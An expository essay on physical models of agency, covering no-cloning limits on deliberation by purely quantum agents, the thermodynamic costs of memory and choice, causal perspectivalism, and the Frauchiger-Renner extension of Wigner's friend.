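The limit on acting doesn't come only from the seemingly arbitrary ban on sets of three. According to Hausmann and colleagues, Spekkens and others were looking in late 2022 for a way to add ordinary probabilities to the theory. This might allow descriptions with the same statistics as {1,2,3}, at least for measurements on one system at a time. That would make forgetting easier, but it wouldn't by itself make the conditional swap possible. The four joint possibilities in the last column of the table, taken with the memory, are not an allowed state of the pair. They can't be a mixture of different allowed states either, because every allowed state of two toy bits covers at least four possibilities.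 Permitting the swap would also require changing the rules for complete knowledge. Hausmann and colleagues tried one looser version of the rules and found that they could no longer define how an observer should update after a measurement.

The toy theory can't violate a Bell inequality, so it can't describe the actual world. But it does show that a theory can allow preparations that an inhabitant can't choose between. An operational table for the toy theory would have one row for {1,2} and another for {1,3}, but it wouldn't show that only an outsider can choose between them.

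### Copying an unknown state

Quantum theory passes this test. The gate that applies one of two operations according to Alice's memory is unitary for any two operations she wants to choose between, so she can prepare $|0\rangle$ or $|+\rangle$ as she likes. But Adlam and colleagues argue that a purely quantum Alice couldn't work out which choice would be better.

They call a system "purely quantum" if it evolves unitarily, with neither collapse nor decoherence. For most of the argument they assume that its surroundings are purely quantum too, so the states it encounters don't come in any particular basis. Their three conditions for agency are that an agent can model the world, use the model to evaluate actions, and reliably perform the best one. The best action is the one with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

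Their example is someone who can walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and the exercise is worth +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. With a 0.8 chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is

$$0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times5=-3,$$

and she should take the bus if that scores higher. To make the comparison she has to run through the same morning several times, with a different action or different weather each time. In a classical machine this is easy, because reading a register leaves its content unchanged, and nobody thinks of each reading as making a copy. In quantum theory, a calculation uses up the state that it starts from. Running the calculation backwards recovers the state but erases the answer.

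The *no-cloning theorem* states that no quantum operation can copy an arbitrary unknown state. Suppose a device copies both basic states onto a system in some ready state $|R\rangle$:

$$|0\rangle|R\rangle\to|0\rangle|0\rangle,\qquad |1\rangle|R\rangle\to|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

Since it acts on each term of a superposition separately, it must turn $(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle)|R\rangle$ into

$$\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

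Two copies of the superposition would instead be

$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle+\alpha\beta\big(|01\rangle+|10\rangle\big).$$

The two expressions agree only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. The device is in effect the CNOT gate that writes in Alice's notebook. The same argument works for any basis, so perfect copying is possible if the agent knows a basis that contains the state.

To model its surroundings, an agent has to get information about them into its memory. If it can't copy an unknown state, it can swap the state with a blank part of its memory, but then the model describes a state that is no longer in the surroundings for the agent to act on. A CNOT gate would leave the system in place and correlate the memory with it. Adlam and colleagues accept that this correlation is a record in some sense, but deny that a purely quantum agent could use it to deliberate.

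Deliberation needs further copies. To compare two actions, represented by the unitary operations $U_1$ and $U_2$, the agent would apply $U_1$ to one copy of the modelled state $|\psi\rangle$ and $U_2$ to another. With a single copy, it might try to apply a superposition of the two operations, which is possible for some pairs. The result would be

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(U_1|\psi\rangle+U_2|\psi\rangle\big),$$

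and nothing in this state shows which part came from which action. Giving the parts unequal weights doesn't help unless the agent already knows which basis to look in.

### Choosing when copies are free

Suppose the surroundings contain any number of systems in the same unknown state, so the agent can get another copy of that state by collecting another system. Adlam and colleagues grant that this agent can model and evaluate, but argue that it still can't choose.

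Say that its goal is to turn a system into $|0\rangle$. It tests $U_1$ on one copy and $U_2$ on another, which gives

$$\big(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle\big)\big(c|0\rangle+d|1\rangle\big).$$

These two qubits should now control a gate that applies the better action to a third copy. If they are in the state $|01\rangle$, the first action has succeeded and the second has failed, so the gate must apply $U_1$. If they are in the state $|10\rangle$, it must apply $U_2$. But a gate acts on each term of a superposition separately, so these two requirements already settle much of what it does in every other case. The final state includes the terms

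$$ad\,|01\rangle\,U_1|\psi\rangle\quad\text{and}\quad bc\,|10\rangle\,U_2|\psi\rangle,$$

and in general the third system undergoes a bit of each action and becomes entangled with the other two. A rule such as "apply $U_1$ whenever $|a|$ is at least as large as $|c|$" isn't linear, so no gate can follow it for all inputs.

In one of their examples, the unknown state is $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}|0\rangle+\tfrac12|1\rangle$, and the agent can either leave a system alone or flip it, exchanging $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Leaving it alone is better, since the system will then pass a test for $|0\rangle$ with probability ¾, compared with ¼ after a flip. The weights in this table are the squared amplitudes after the agent has tested each action once:

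| Leaving alone | Flipping | Weight | What the gate does to the third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | 9/16 | leaves it alone |
| fails | succeeds | 1/16 | flips it |
| succeeds | succeeds | 3/16 | applies an equal blend of the two |
| fails | fails | 3/16 | applies an equal blend of the two |

The third system then passes the test for $|0\rangle$ with probability 0.625. If the agent left every system alone, without deliberating, the probability would be 0.75. The blending explains only part of this shortfall, because with a gate that left the system alone in both tied cases, the probability would still be only about 0.72.

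However, this circuit tests each action only once. An agent with unlimited copies could instead test each action on ten copies, use a reversible circuit to count the successes and compare the two counts, and let the result control the final gate. In the example, leaving the system alone would have the higher count with a weight of 98.6 per cent, and further tests would bring this arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Two almost equally good actions would take many more tests to separate, but choosing the worse one would make little difference.

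So linearity rules out a gate that picks the better action perfectly for every unknown state, but not one that picks it reliably, which is all the third condition requires. Adlam and colleagues might answer that a count spread over many qubits already behaves rather like a classical record. That seems fair, though the circuit involves no decoherence. The stronger part of their case is the no-cloning theorem. As they acknowledge, real surroundings don't contain many identical copies of whatever an agent needs to think about.

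### Imperfect copies

An agent that finds only one copy could try to make imperfect ones. The usual measure of quality is *fidelity*, the probability that a copy passes a test for being the original. The best operation that works equally well for every qubit state makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6. For $M$ copies, the best fidelity is

$$F=\frac{2M+1}{3M},$$

which is 7/9 for three copies and ¾ for four, and falls towards 2/3 as the number grows. A state chosen at random has an average fidelity of ½. So an agent that kept the original and used a random state as its second "copy" would average ¾ over the two, not far below the 5/6 of the best copying operation. The more actions an agent wants to compare, the worse its copies get.

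The agent could make one copy better at the expense of the others, but then a good action tested on a poor copy might look worse than a bad action tested on a good one. Another method produces perfect copies of certain sets of states, but only some of the time. To know whether it had worked, the agent would need a measurement with a definite result, which a purely quantum system never gets.

Adlam and colleagues calculated how well four circuits would do on 26 test states, spread fairly evenly over the possible states of a qubit. The goal was again $|0\rangle$. Each circuit received either several perfect copies of the state or imperfect clones made from a single original.

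| Actions that the circuit tests | Average fidelity with perfect copies | Average fidelity with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Leave alone, flip | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Leave alone, Hadamard, flip | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Leave alone, three other rotations | 0.659 | 0.658 |

On average, the clones do almost exactly as well as the perfect copies, because the clones are entangled with one another and the circuits use the correlations. Adlam and colleagues don't count this as deliberation, since entangled qubits aren't separate models of the world. All the circuits score only slightly better than the ½ that a random state scores.

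The circuit in the top row tests only the flip, applies it if the test succeeds, and otherwise leaves the system alone. It scores as well as the circuit that tests both actions, so comparing them did not improve the score here. But these results cover only four designs and do not set a limit on what others could achieve. Adlam and colleagues say that finding a better design is an open problem.

### Which agents the argument excludes

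The argument does not apply to an agent whose surroundings are always in states from a known basis. If every system is either $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, the agent can copy it as often as it likes. A circuit can then use the copies to test both leaving the system alone and flipping it. Exactly one of these actions succeeds, and the circuit applies that one with certainty. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit of quantum agency.

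Decoherence supplies such a basis for objects of everyday size, so the result does not apply to human beings, even on Everett's view that nothing ever collapses. A person in Everett's universe evolves unitarily as part of a larger whole, but her surroundings constantly copy facts about where things are, and she can copy those facts too. "Purely quantum" is therefore much narrower than "obeying quantum theory", and the result is no objection to modelling an agent as a physical system. Nor does the result apply to the agents that Laux and Cavalcanti ran on a quantum processor, because the experimenters knew the basis in which each record would be. A quantum computer has such a basis only because its users prepare the inputs in it. If it received systems at random from surroundings with no preferred basis, it would face the same difficulty.

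The conclusion also depends on how agency is defined. Russell and Norvig's textbook ranks agents by sophistication. The simplest are reflex agents such as a thermostat, followed by a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of which parts of the floor it has covered. Next come a robot taxi that looks for a route that will arrive on time, and one that scores the possible routes for time, cost and comfort. The argument concerns the last kind. A reflex agent performs a single calculation on each input, which needs no copies, so a purely quantum system can do it exactly. The line between following a fixed rule and comparing options is blurred in a classical world, but Adlam and colleagues point out that quantum theory makes it sharp, because only the comparison requires copying. Others start from a different idea of agency. The University of Konstanz's *Can a quantum system have agency?* introduces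 *Projective Simulation in Action*, a book in which Thomas Müller and Hans Briegel ask whether an inanimate system could literally act. The answer depends partly on whether there are ever real options to choose from.

Adlam and colleagues argue that a fixed rule, such as a table listing the best action for each input, could not replace deliberation in a complex environment, because the table would be impossibly long and would not help with new goals or unfamiliar inputs. They cite proofs by Richens and colleagues that any system that succeeds at long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain a predictive model of its environment. They also argue that a trained neural network does a great deal of copying, since the value at one node feeds many nodes in the next layer.

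This argument is persuasive for a varied world, but in a simple one an agent may do just as well without deliberating. In the earlier game, Alice had to say whether a photon was $|0\rangle$ or $|+\rangle$, and no strategy could be right more than 85.4 per cent of the time. A purely quantum circuit can reach that limit by rotating the photon, recording it with a CNOT gate and giving the corresponding answer. The circuit never compares strategies, because a physicist did that beforehand. The external treatment assumes that Alice has the best strategy and doesn't explain how she found it. A purely quantum agent can follow that strategy, but if the argument is right, it couldn't have found it by comparing the alternatives on the photon it was given.

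### Agents with classical parts

Sally Shrapnel, a physicist at the University of Queensland, replies in Ziua News' *Poate conștiința să fie cuantică?* (2026) that the argument's model of agency depends on a particular view of what is real in the quantum world. She thinks a quantum model of agency might be less restrictive if quantum states reflect our knowledge. For example, an agent could interact continuously with its surroundings and settle gradually on a decision, without comparing separate models of the world. Such an agent could combine classical and quantum processing.

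Reinterpreting the states doesn't seem to be enough. In the toy theory, every state describes somebody's knowledge, yet cloning is impossible. A cloning operation would have to turn {1,2} and a blank {1,2} into two copies of {1,2}, and turn {1,3} and the same blank into two copies of {1,3}. The two starting states have two joint possibilities in common, while the two final states have only one, and no permutation can change how many possibilities two sets share. Shrapnel's other suggestion is more promising, because an agent that settles on a decision without running through the alternatives doesn't need the copies. But such an agent wouldn't meet the second of the three conditions, so the disagreement is partly about what deliberation is.

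A mixed agent can meet all three conditions if its classical part does the comparing. Adlam and colleagues mention a 2021 design by Kewming, Shrapnel and Milburn as an example of classical processing in an agent whose surroundings and senses may be quantum. They are more skeptical of a fully quantum agent in classical surroundings. If it doesn't know the basis in which the surroundings appear, it is effectively facing unknown quantum states, and if it does, they say, it isn't meaningfully different from a classical agent.

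The second half of this dilemma looks too strong. An agent can receive all its inputs in a known basis and still use superpositions while processing them, as a quantum computer does when it works on an ordinary number, and it may reach the answer faster than any classical machine. Adlam concedes in Ziua News that a quantum calculation might speed up part of the process, but she maintains that agency as a whole depends on the classical regime.

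The need for copies also causes trouble for some quantum theories of the mind. D'Ariano and Faggin propose that a conscious experience is a pure quantum state. Since nobody can clone an unknown state, this would explain why an experience is private. But then it is hard to see how anyone could remember or think about an experience. They answer that the brain prepares the same state many times and measures the copies. Adlam and colleagues ask where these copies come from. If the state is unknown, the brain can't produce them. If the state always belongs to a fixed basis, the brain can, but so could somebody else, and the theory would no longer explain why the experience is private.

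Robert Kane's theory of free will faces a milder version of the problem. Kane thinks we act freely when we are torn between two options and an undetermined process in the brain decides between them. No-cloning would be no obstacle if the person first worked out the consequences of both options classically and quantum randomness only broke the tie. But Kane places the randomness throughout the effort of deciding. Someone undecided between two options may think of a third, and she then needs a new model of the world to evaluate it. Adlam and colleagues ask how she could make one if she were already in a superposition of intending the first two.

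## Energy, records and why agents act on the future

When Alice tilts her polaroid at noon, she changes what happens to the next photon, but not what happened to the one that arrived a minute earlier. The external treatment assumes this. Its causality axiom rules out any effect of later settings on earlier outcomes, and its circuit diagrams put inputs before outputs. The physical treatment has to derive the same result, because the laws that govern Alice work equally well in both directions of time. Every gate in her circuit has an inverse, so the circuit run backwards is also a possible history.

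The usual explanation uses entropy. A *macrostate* is a coarse description, such as a temperature and a volume, that fits very many microscopic arrangements. Its entropy is $k$ times the logarithm of the number of those arrangements, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Entropy tends to grow because high-entropy macrostates contain far more arrangements. But the same reasoning implies that entropy was also higher in the past, so physicists add the *past hypothesis*, that the universe started with very low entropy.

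### A stone and a pond

Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, asks what a pond would have done if a stone had not fallen into it. The answer depends on what we hold fixed. The pond stays flat if we hold the past fixed, but if we hold the future fixed, rings still spread from a spot that nothing hit, so earlier waves must have converged there by themselves. The laws of mechanics allow this, but we dismiss it because undisturbed water settles down. We therefore hold the past fixed and say that the stone changed the future. Pearl's do-operator is asymmetric in the same way, since it cuts a variable off from its earlier causes but keeps its later effects.

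On this account, the direction comes from an imbalance that existed before the impact. The stone had far more energy than the average thermal energy of a water molecule, and the waves are a step in evening this out. A stone with no more energy than that would leave no detectable waves. Two balls that collide without friction don't provide a direction either. If their earlier velocities are fixed, the collision changed the later ones, and if the later ones are fixed, it changed the earlier ones. People still say the collision caused the later velocities, which Rovelli attributes to people's own orientation in time.

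In ordinary life we sometimes hold the future fixed. In Rovelli's example, a friend says she has just turned on a light, and one might reason that if she hadn't, we must have left it on when we went out. The pond argument therefore shows only that holding the future fixed usually leads to wildly improbable histories for events that dissipate energy, not that logic requires us to hold the past fixed.

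### What a choice costs

The stone is an agent only in a weak sense. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, notes that a physicist studying a gas can treat whatever compresses it as an agent, such as a hand on a piston or wind pushing air down a mountain, because she ignores why it moves. He distinguishes this from an *independent agent*, such as a person, whose internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct. In both cases, agency appears when a description leaves out some physical links.

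Suppose a few macroscopic variables describe Alice and her laboratory. We can usually predict these variables from one another well enough while ignoring everything else. This approximation fails while Alice is deciding, when the same macroscopic past can lead to either an upright or a tilted polaroid. Determinism can still hold, because many microscopic arrangements fit that past and they don't all lead to the same polaroid position.

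Anyone who sees which of $N$ alternatives occurred gains $\log_2N$ bits of information. Rovelli argues that the information has to come from somewhere, and that growing entropy pays for it. He illustrates this with a hot system, the agent, at temperature $T_a$, and a cold one, the world, at $T_w$. The world has $N$ parts. Now and then the agent touches one of them and passes on some heat $Q$. The parts were equally warm before, and for a while one of them is warmer than the rest, so a macroscopic trace shows which alternative occurred. The entropy gained has to exceed the information produced:

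$$k\ln N<Q\left(\frac1{T_w}-\frac1{T_a}\right).$$

For two alternatives, an agent at 310 K (roughly body temperature) and a world at 300 K, $Q$ must be more than $8.9\times10^{-20}$ joules. As the agent gets hotter, this minimum falls toward $kT_w\ln2$, or about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. If the temperatures are equal, no amount of heat is enough.

$kT\ln2$ is also *Landauer's bound*, the least heat that erasing one bit must release into surroundings at temperature $T$. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has entropy $k\ln2$. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Alice therefore releases at least this much heat whenever she clears a random bit from her notebook for reuse. The bound is very small. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) puts the energy from one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells,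 at about 0.5 electronvolts, which is 28 times the bound at 300 K.

The hot system may not really be choosing. Nothing in it favours one part of the world over another, and a hot poker that brushed against one of several cups would fit the model equally well. Rovelli also concedes that a chess computer's choice produces no entropy, because the computer follows rules and its macroscopic state already determines the move. A real computer does give off heat, but for other reasons. The same goes for Alice if she tilts the polaroid because her memory, which is one of the macroscopic variables, holds a 1. The bound therefore applies only to the part of her behaviour that isn't determined by the reasons included in the description. This makes it an odd measure of choice, since someone with excellent reasons can be entirely predictable.

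It works better as an explanation of why actions affect the future and not the past. Rovelli points out that memory and action have nearly the same structure, because a memory is a trace that the world leaves on an agent and an action leaves a trace on the world. Both require an imbalance in the past and a system that keeps the trace for some time before heat degrades it. If he is right, Alice's actions affect tomorrow for the same reason that her notebook contains yesterday's results.

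### Memory that doesn't help prediction

A memory can waste energy even before anyone erases it. Still and colleagues consider a system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$, such as a molecule in a cell, while a changing signal drives it. Let $s_t$ be the system's state and $x_t$ the signal at time $t$. The *mutual information* $I[s;x]$ is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The system's memory of the present signal is $I_{\text{mem}}=I[s_t;x_t]$, and its predictive information is $I_{\text{pred}}=I[s_t;x_{t+1}]$. Still and colleagues prove that when the signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, the average work dissipated is

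$$W_{\text{diss}}=kT\,(I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}}),$$

with information in natural units, in which one bit is $\ln2$. The correlation between the system and the current signal is a kind of *free energy*, meaning energy available for work. Once the signal has changed, only the correlation with its new value counts, and the rest is wasted. They call the useless part "nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is a bit that keeps its value nine times in ten, and the system has a perfect record of the present value. The record contains 1 bit about the present value but only 0.53 bits about the next one. The other 0.47 bits require about $1.3\times10^{-21}$ joules at each step. This energy would be the full $kT\ln2$ if the signal were a new coin toss each time, and zero if the signal never changed.

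The system can dissipate more energy as it relaxes after each change, so the nostalgia gives only a minimum for the dissipation over a whole run. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found in simple models that the nostalgia accounts for all the dissipation if the signal changes extremely slowly. Still and colleagues also tighten Landauer's bound by adding the nostalgia to the information erased. A computer that keeps a memory can therefore approach Landauer's limit only if the memory is as predictive as possible.

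This is a reason for a memory to be about the future even if nobody wants a prediction. It isn't a reason to have a memory, because a stone that doesn't respond to the signal has no nostalgia. The proof also assumes a direction of time rather than deriving one, because it lets the system relax towards equilibrium after each change. And it assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it covers Alice when she watches the photons but not when her actions change what she will see next.

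### A machine that learns what its actions do

*Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans, 2023) describes a machine that affects what it senses. This *causal agent* is an open system with sensors, actuators and a learning machine, and a power supply keeps it far from equilibrium. The world does work on a sensor and raises its free energy, as when a particle strikes a hanging pendulum and lifts it. An actuator does work on the world and loses free energy, as when the agent releases a raised pendulum that swings down and knocks a particle away. Random jolts from the surroundings occasionally cause errors in both sensors and actuators.

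Their simplest agent fires particles at a hill. High-energy particles go over the top and never return, while low-energy ones roll back. Let $a$ be 1 for a high-energy particle and 0 for a low-energy one, and let $s$ be 1 if the particle returns and 0 if it doesn't, so $s$ is always the opposite of $a$. The agent starts by firing both kinds equally often. Whenever nothing returns, it reduces its probability $p$ of firing a high-energy particle:

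$$p\to(1-\lambda)p.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, ten losses reduce $p$ from 0.5 to 0.17, and another ten reduce it to 0.06. The agent wastes less and less energy. Under this account, it has learned the causal relation that low-energy particles come back.

A more general agent uses its record of actions to predict what it will sense, and adjusts its internal settings when the prediction is wrong. With one binary action and one binary sensation, there are four functions it could learn: the sensation is always 0, always 1, the same as the action, or its opposite. Only the last two give the agent any control over what it senses. Milburn and colleagues say that causal relations "just are" the settings the learning machine reaches. They conclude that the agent can act only towards the "thermodynamic future" and know only the "thermodynamic past", because its sensors, actuators and learning machine all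 dissipate energy.

They also argue that the machine makes the fewest errors when it dissipates the least power, and that its goal therefore comes from thermodynamics and not from a designer. But their derivation assumes that feedback minimises the energy change. They think evolution would probably select such a goal, which is plausible for many organisms. Still, an agent that needed to get particles over the hill would require the opposite feedback, and would lose more energy the better it learned. Thermodynamics limits how well either agent can learn, but it doesn't determine which goal an agent has.

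*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes another gap. The agent can learn by acting completely at random, and then it controls only its response to the results. Milburn and Shrapnel accept that the model is "too simple to ground the concept of agential volition".

If causal relations are nothing more than the settings of Alice's learning machine, it is also hard to call the machine mistaken when we would like to. For example, the faulty source would lead the machine to conclude that a tilted polaroid always produces a click, though the polaroid wouldn't always do so if someone tilted it in every run. The agent's actions must also be independent of whatever else affects its sensations, and having dissipative parts doesn't guarantee that.

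### Price's view from inside deliberation

The philosopher Huw Price starts from the experience of deliberating. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of those who use them, so creatures in other circumstances would apply the same concepts differently. An agent can't usefully deliberate about something if she already knows how it turned out. According to the summary of the argument in *$\Psi$-Epistemic Quantum Cosmology?* (2016), the entropy gradient lets us know the past but not the future, so we deliberate about the future, and this gives causation its direction.

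*A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics*, an earlier paper by Price, argues that even if the direction reflects our perspective, we can't adopt another one. We hold the past fixed because we use "what if" questions to deliberate, and although our orientation in time could have been different, we can't change it.

James Woodward, who defines causation by interventions, objects that Price's approach makes causes depend too much on humans. In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) reply that the causal agent isn't human, and that all agents with the same physical constraints would agree about what causes what. They also report Price's own reply, that interventions are a "Trojan Horse" for people like Woodward, because the notion of an intervention already contains the agent's direction in time. DeWitt rejects a premise of Price's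 argument and holds that our concerns can help us identify causes without making the causal relation depend on us.

In what he considers his strongest argument, Price imagines a part of the universe where entropy grows in the opposite direction. Milburn and Shrapnel apply this to the hill. When time runs backwards, the actuator and sensor swap roles, but the correlation between the two records stays the same. They speculate that no agent could tell from its own experience which way time runs in the universe as a whole.

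Rovelli thinks Price is right about why we care about causes, but adds that we can also talk about causes where no deliberation is involved, as when a meteorite makes a crater on the Moon. The two views seem to differ about a region that has ponds but nobody in it, and where entropy grows in the opposite time direction from ours. The pond argument would put effects in the direction in which entropy grows there, whereas on Price's view we could presumably keep using our own direction.

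Price's argument from knowledge also has trouble with facts about the past that have left Alice no record. If she loses a page of her notebook, she may not know whether yesterday's third photon produced a click, but she still can't change the result by tilting her polaroid today. According to *Making and breaking symmetries in mind and life*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives an answer that doesn't depend on what Alice knows. She argues that the present macrostate *screens off* correlations with the past. Once we take that macrostate into account, we learn nothing more about yesterday's photon from Alice's choice, though we can learn a good deal about tomorrow's. If Ismael is right, Alice can exploit an objective difference between past and future when she deliberates.

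Even a complete explanation of records would not explain why agents face choices. In *The Practical Arrow*, Price (2024) stresses the difference between spectators, who only observe, and players, who also act. A creature with senses and a memory but no way of moving anything would know more about the past than the future, but it would never face a choice.

### Is the causal agent circular?

In the hill example, $s$ and $a$ are opposites of each other. The action counts as the cause only because one device is an actuator and the other a sensor. If telling the devices apart requires knowing what causes what, the model assumes the causal direction it was meant to explain. Milburn and colleagues do use causal language to describe the devices, saying that the forces on an actuator come from inside the agent and those on a sensor come from outside. They also say that the thermodynamic differences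 "must be built into" the devices.

We can remove most of the causal language by defining actuators and sensors in terms of free energy. In the direction of time in which total entropy grows, an actuator is a device that loses free energy when it interacts with the world, and a sensor is one that gains it. This definition doesn't mention causes, so the account need not be circular.

But the definition misclassifies some things. It makes a stone an actuator as it cools at night and a sensor as it warms in the morning. Requiring a learning machine would exclude the stone, but it wouldn't help with an avalanche photodiode, a photon detector Alice might well use. A voltage keeps this device ready to discharge, and a single photon sets off a pulse of current. The detector loses free energy as it registers the photon, so the definition makes it an actuator. To call it a sensor, we have to say that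 the photon triggered the discharge, which is a causal claim. A defender could apply the definition only to the start of the process, when the photon gives its energy to an electron in the detector. But many other things happened just before the discharge, and identifying which one started it also takes causal knowledge.

Rovelli's hot and cold systems avoid this problem because they have no sensors or actuators to tell apart, but they are much less like what we ordinarily call agents. Price needs a description of deliberation that doesn't already contain the direction it is supposed to explain. *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* suggests rewriting the standard dynamic models of deliberation in an "atemporal key", and presents this as a plausible but unfinished project.

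## Agents who use quantum theory and are described by it

So far, Alice has used quantum theory to reason about photons. If she is a physical system too, other people can use the theory to reason about her, including what she has concluded from it. They can also measure her memory, and she can make predictions about the results.

### Wigner's friend

Suppose Alice is in a sealed laboratory with a qubit in the state $|+\rangle$ and measures it in the Z basis. She sees a 0 or a 1, and from then on describes the qubit as $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$. Wigner, outside, treats her measurement as a CNOT gate. He describes the qubit and her memory as

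$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\big).$$

Wigner thought this description absurd for a laboratory with a person in it, and concluded that quantum mechanics could not have unlimited validity. Frauchiger and Renner (2018), in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, reply that the two descriptions don't contradict each other. Wigner hasn't heard the result, so his state correctly gives each value of the qubit a probability of one half.

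The physicist David Deutsch later pointed out that Wigner could test his description by measuring the laboratory as a whole. Frauchiger and Renner call the two relevant results "fail" and "ok":

$$|\text{fail}\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\big),\qquad |\text{ok}\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle-|11\rangle\big).$$

These are the laboratory's versions of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. As *Multi-agent paradoxes beyond quantum theory* explains, a measurement in this basis gives the same statistics as an X measurement on the qubit would have given before Alice measured it. Using his state, Wigner predicts "fail" every time. If Alice's measurement had collapsed the state, he would get each result half the time.

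Alice draws the Heisenberg cut around the qubit, while Wigner draws it around the whole laboratory. Frauchiger and Renner devised a thought experiment in which this difference leads to conflicting predictions.

### A chain of certain predictions

The experiment needs four people. Alice and Bob are in separate sealed laboratories. Ursula will measure Alice's laboratory and Wigner will measure Bob's. All four know the whole procedure.

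Alice starts by measuring a quantum coin that gives heads with probability $\tfrac13$ and tails with probability $\tfrac23$. If she gets heads, she prepares a qubit in the state $|0\rangle$, and if she gets tails, she prepares it in $|+\rangle$. She sends the qubit to Bob, who measures it in the Z basis. Let $a$ be Alice's result, 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let $b$ be Bob's. Before Bob measures, an outsider who leaves out Alice's memory describes the coin and the qubit as

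$$\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|0\rangle|0\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|1\rangle|+\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(|00\rangle+|10\rangle+|11\rangle\big).$$

Ursula then measures Alice's laboratory and announces her result, $u$. Finally, Wigner measures Bob's laboratory and gets $w$. Each result is either "ok" or "fail".

Suppose Ursula announces "ok". In the part of the state where Bob's qubit is 0, the coin is an equal sum of heads and tails, so Alice's laboratory is in the state $|\text{fail}\rangle$ and Ursula could not have got "ok". Bob must therefore have seen 1. The only term with $b=1$ is $|11\rangle$, so Alice must have seen tails. She then sent Bob a qubit in the state $|+\rangle$, and his measurement put his laboratory in the state $|\text{fail}\rangle$, so Wigner must get "fail".

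The trouble is that Wigner sometimes gets "ok" in such a run. Ursula gets "ok" with probability $\tfrac16$, which leaves Bob's laboratory in the state $|11\rangle$. This state is an equal blend of "ok" and "fail", so Wigner gets each half the time. The probability that both get "ok" is therefore

$$\tfrac16\times\tfrac12=\tfrac1{12}.$$

The four repeat the procedure until this happens, which takes 12 rounds on average. In that round, Wigner can work out in advance that he is certain to get "fail", but he gets "ok".

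Each step relies on comparing two results, and each comparison follows from the same state.

| Results compared | What the state implies |
|---|---|
| Ursula's and Bob's | $u=$ ok never occurs with $b=0$ |
| Bob's and Alice's | $b=1$ never occurs with $a=0$ |
| Alice's and Wigner's | $a=1$ never occurs with $w=$ ok |
| Ursula's and Wigner's | both are ok in one round out of 12 |

No list of four results can satisfy the first three rows and also have $u=w=$ ok. But nobody could observe all four results, because Ursula's measurement disturbs Alice's record and Wigner's disturbs Bob's. In the argument, the agents instead infer one another's results.

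Frauchiger and Renner's argument uses three assumptions, which del Rio and Renner (2024) restate as rules of reasoning in *Reply to: Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory*. Rule Q lets an agent apply quantum theory to any system around her, even one that contains other agents, as long as she isn't part of it herself. If the theory gives an outcome probability 1, she may be certain of it. Under rule C, if Alice is certain that Bob is certain of an outcome, she may be certain of it too. Under rule S, an agent who is certain of two different outcomes for one measurement has reached a contradiction. Frauchiger and Renner's theorem is that no theory in which their thought experiment can take place is compatible with all three assumptions.

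Bob needs C to predict Wigner's result. If he sees 1, he becomes certain that Wigner will get "fail". He can't derive this from Q himself, because Wigner will be measuring Bob, and Q doesn't cover systems that contain the person doing the reasoning. He can only use C to adopt the prediction from Alice, who is outside his laboratory.

One can also treat the predictions themselves as physical records. *A Consistent Approach to Modeling Quantum Observers* (2025) gives Alice and Bob an extra qubit each, which they flip when they come to believe their statement about the experiment. In a round where Ursula gets "ok", Alice's laboratory ends up in a superposition of two states, one in which she saw heads and made no prediction and one in which she saw tails and predicted "fail". Bob's belief qubit is still in a definite state when Wigner begins his measurement, but the prediction it records is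 wrong half the time. Bob got that prediction from a record in Alice's laboratory that no longer has a definite value.

### Which assumption to give up

The theorem doesn't show which of the three assumptions is false. The obvious way to reject Q is to say that quantum theory fails for systems as large as a laboratory. Objective collapse theories do this by adding a physical process that collapses the state of large objects. Alice's measurement would then leave the coin in one definite state. Ursula could get "ok" whatever Bob had seen, so her result would no longer imply that $b=1$.

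Many-worlds theories, which follow Everett, reject assumption S. *A No-Go Theorem for Observer-Independent Facts* (Brukner, 2018) cites them as an example of theories that violate the single-world assumption used in an earlier version of the argument. If both of Alice's results occur, then "Alice saw tails" is true in one branch and false in another, and the statement doesn't justify a prediction about the experiment as a whole.

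A QBist can keep Q and S and reject C. If outcomes and beliefs belong to individual agents, Bob's certainty is only a fact about Bob. Wigner may take it into account but need not share it.

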